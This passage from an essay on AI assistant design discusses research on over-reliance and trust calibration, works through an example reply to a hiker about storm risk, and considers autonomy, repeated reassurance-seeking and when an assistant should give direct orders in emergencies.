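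Most of the experiments used a simulated AI system, which let the researchers control how often it was right. They repeated the science task with a small Llama model, again with 30 people in each group. The table gives the results for when users' trust was low or high.

| Outcome | Same behaviour throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision correct, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
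| Correct advice rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The gains are large, but a delay may explain part of them. When the simulated system gave supporting reasons, participants had to wait 15 seconds before making a final choice. The comparisons are also not fully random. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, but the explanations could change who later reported low or high trust, so the people compared at each trust level may have differed.

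A commercial assistant would also have to know how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier answers and outcomes, and none reliably identified moments of low or high trust. A hiker is unlikely to rate her trust after every reply, and she often won't know whether the last reply was right. Even if she did rate her trust, the ratings might not predict how much she relies on the assistant. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies, found that when reported trust fell, reliance did not consistently change to match.

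Adapting to a user's trust also risks manipulation, which Srinivasan and Thomason warn against. They recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. An assistant could reasonably give a sceptical hiker more detail about a storm warning. But if it hasn't checked for official alerts, it should say so to every user, including one whose trust is already low. Withholding this to keep her following the advice would be deceptive.

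### Deciding first, pausing and checking a source

Some designs try to make every user think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several, including one that made people decide before they saw the AI system's advice. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a developer who relied on user ratings might remove them.

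Deciding first is not enough by itself. Everyone in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments decided first, but Llama's users still accepted more than half of its wrong advice when their trust was high and its behaviour stayed the same.

The researchers also tried making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice when their trust was high, which gave them time to consider it. This reduced inappropriate reliance and made their decisions more accurate. When trust was low, showing a message that "the AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared had little effect.

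A ten-second delay hardly matters to a hiker at breakfast, but it would be disastrous for a pilot who has to respond to a collision warning within five seconds.

The harm done by rejecting good advice depends on how much better the assistant is than its user. In the earlier example, the assistant was right on 36 of the 42 questions where it and the beginner disagreed. Suppose a prompt leads the beginner to reject half of the assistant's six wrong answers, but also one in six of its 36 right answers. He gains three correct decisions and loses six, so he ends up with 87 correct answers out of 100, instead of the 90 he would have had by following the assistant every time.

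Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated system was much closer to its users in ability. Its better-calibrated version was right 71 percent of the time, while people answering the science questions without it were right 67 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, the system was right in only about 55 percent of their disagreements, so extra doubt did little harm. The doctors were right 74 percent of the time unaided, slightly more often than the system. The same interventions could do more harm than good with an assistant that is far better than its user. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem in that case.

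These sums treat all mistakes as equally bad, but on a mountain some are much worse than others. The local hiker loses $100 by cancelling and $5,000 if a storm catches her. She therefore saves $4,900 if a prompt leads her to reject a false reassurance, and loses the same amount if it leads her to reject a correct warning. That is as much as she would lose by cancelling 49 safe trips. Developers therefore have a better reason to add a pause or a check before she acts on "it's fine" than before she acts on "turn back".

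*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it provided sources. But sources can only help people who look at them, and some participants in Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's experiment never checked anything. An assistant should therefore include the important facts from the source in its reply and tell the user where to find it.

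### A reply to a hiker

Suppose a hiker at a trailhead asks at seven in the morning whether it is safe to walk an exposed ridge that afternoon, given the risk of a storm. A good reply might read as follows, using invented times and the 5 percent chance from the earlier examples.

> I recommend being off the ridge by noon. When I checked at 7:05, no official weather alert was in force, and the National Weather Service forecast for the ridge, issued at 4:30 this morning, gave a 5 percent chance of a thunderstorm between noon and 6 p.m. Storms occur on about 5 of every 100 afternoons with a forecast like this. A storm is unlikely, but lightning on an open ridge can kill you, and there is no shelter up there. I haven't checked the condition of the trail, and I don't know how fast you walk. If clouds start building upwards or you hear thunder, you should head down at once, even if you're close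 to the top. I also recommend checking the forecast again or calling the ranger station before you leave the trees.

The advice comes first because the hiker may not read the rest carefully. It also suits people who would act at different levels of risk, because starting early is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling for both the local hiker and the visitor who flew in. Both have the number, so they can disagree with the advice if their circumstances are unusual.

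The hiker can tell from the times how old the information is, which the man on the diverted flight to Dallas couldn't tell from Gemini's answer. If the request for alerts fails, the assistant should say, "I couldn't check for official alerts, so I don't know whether one is in force," and tell her to check before setting out.

The answer says that the 5 percent refers to afternoons with a similar forecast, so that she doesn't take it to mean rain over 5 percent of the ridge. It also has to state the consequence because 5 percent sounds small, and even larger risks sounded small to many players in the road-salting game.

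The reply should mention only the gaps that could change the decision. A blocked trail or a slow pace could keep her on the ridge into the afternoon, so she needs to know that the assistant has not allowed for either. If the assistant listed everything it hadn't checked, she would probably ignore the list.

The sign to turn back accounts for what the assistant can't know at seven in the morning. In the earlier example, gathering clouds raised the chance of a storm enough that even the visitor should turn back, and she can see them without a charged phone or a signal. Naming the sign in advance gives her a rule to follow when she is tired and close to the summit.

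She can use the official source to check the assistant's account and get a newer forecast. Naming the page and the ranger station is more useful than telling her to "consult the authorities", which leaves her to work out who they are and what to ask.

An assistant that tells a hiker "You should be fine" would be right on 95 of every 100 such afternoons, so the hiker could hear it for months without discovering that the assistant had never checked the weather. The answer also leaves out how bad a storm would be and whose tolerance for risk the assistant has assumed.

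A blanket disclaimer has the opposite fault. "I'm an AI and can't guarantee your safety, and mountain weather can change quickly" is equally true whether the chance of a storm is 1 percent or 60 percent.

One weakness of the full reply is its length. Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length can raise trust without helping people spot mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that people may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more thought than they can give. A hiker who asks again from the ridge, tired and with a dying phone, should get one or two sentences. The experiments support parts of the reply, such as giving a number with a recommendation, but they didn't test the parts together.

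### An adult who decides to go anyway

Suppose the visitor reads the reply and decides to stay on the ridge until three. If he understands the risk but values the trip more than the assistant assumed, the disagreement is about values, and the decision is his. Both OpenAI and Anthropic give substantial weight to this kind of choice. Repeating the warning would give him no new information and might lead him to skip the next one.

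He may instead be going because he wrongly believes, for example, that storms never reach the ridge before evening. The assistant can respect his autonomy without agreeing with him, so it should correct the mistake clearly. If he still wants to go, it should help him choose a turnaround time, pack a headlamp and leave his route with a friend.

Planning help, such as the packing list Gemini gave the novices on Mount Shasta, can make a climb seem better prepared than it is. But a hiker who is refused help may go anyway, without a headlamp. Suppose planning help reduces a determined hiker's risk by 30 percent. Refusing would prevent more harm only if it kept more than 30 percent of such hikers at home. But if the offer of help led 50 percent more people to go, the total harm would be 5 percent higher than if nobody had received help.

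The answer depends on the plan, which is clear even without exact figures. Helping someone set a turnaround time makes an ordinary ridge walk safer. A beginner who wants to cross a glacier alone needs a guide more than a better packing list, and the assistant should say so instead of writing a list that implies he is ready.

The case for autonomy is also weaker when someone else bears the risk. A parent who takes a small child along is choosing for both of them, and a reckless climber may endanger the rescuers. OpenAI tells its models to refuse to take part in dangerous activities with users aged 13 to 17, to offer them safer alternatives and to encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. The boy on Crown Mountain was 16, but OpenAI's rules did not apply because he had used Claude.

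### A nervous flyer who keeps asking

A passenger who is afraid of flying might ask an assistant whether her flight is safe. She deserves a direct answer, including the risk per boarding and a reminder that driving instead would usually be more dangerous. If she asks again ten minutes later, and then four more times, it is less clear what would help.

One view is that the assistant should keep answering. The facts are true, each reply does her no harm, and a refusal could frighten her more. She might take it as a sign that something is wrong, or decide to drive.

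Therapists who treat anxiety often discourage repeated reassurance because the relief is brief and the person learns to deal with returning doubt by asking again. An assistant makes this easy because it will keep answering the same question. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Asking six times whether one flight is safe doesn't meet that definition, but a passenger who asks all night before every trip may be close to it.

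When a nervous flyer keeps asking whether her flight is safe, an assistant can reasonably answer fully the first time and briefly the second. After that, it can tell her that nothing has changed since she last asked and that another answer probably won't calm her for long. It could offer to explain what turbulence feels like, or suggest that she tell a flight attendant she is nervous. If the fear keeps returning, a therapist or a fear-of-flying course could help more.

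The assistant shouldn't make its promise stronger each time she asks. If "very unlikely" becomes "completely safe" on the fifth request, it has rewarded her for asking again by telling her something false. It also has to read every message, because the sixth might contain something new and not be a request for reassurance. She might write that the crew has told passengers to brace, or that she has chest pain.

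### When to give an order

In an emergency, giving a probability can delay action. If the hiker writes from the ridge that she can hear thunder, the reply should begin "Get off the ridge now." TCAS likewise gives pilots an instruction without the probability of a collision.

An order is justified when there is little time and the same action is right at every plausible level of risk. The hiker doesn't need to know whether her chance of being struck in the next half hour is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, because going down is a small inconvenience compared with losing her life. For the same reason, "stay alert" was poor advice before the Montecito mudslide.

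Conditional instructions can fail too. One example from the triage tests was the advice to check for ketoacidosis before going to hospital. Someone who is already confused or struggling to breathe needs to be told to call an ambulance immediately.

The objection to orders is that an assistant can be wrong, and an order discourages the user from noticing the mistake. For example, ordering a hiker to run down the nearest gully could send her over a cliff. A general assistant lacks the testing record that justifies obeying TCAS.

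The assistant should therefore only order actions that are safe in almost any version of the emergency, such as leaving the summit by the route she came up or calling the local emergency number. Rescuers and doctors should make the decisions that depend on the terrain or a medical examination, since they can ask questions and take responsibility. The assistant should avoid giving orders about minor risks, because people may stop responding to its orders.

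If emergency officials have issued instructions, the assistant should pass them on word for word and not add a competing plan. A resident who follows the assistant's route could block a road that officials have reserved for fire engines, even if that route is the shorter way to safety.
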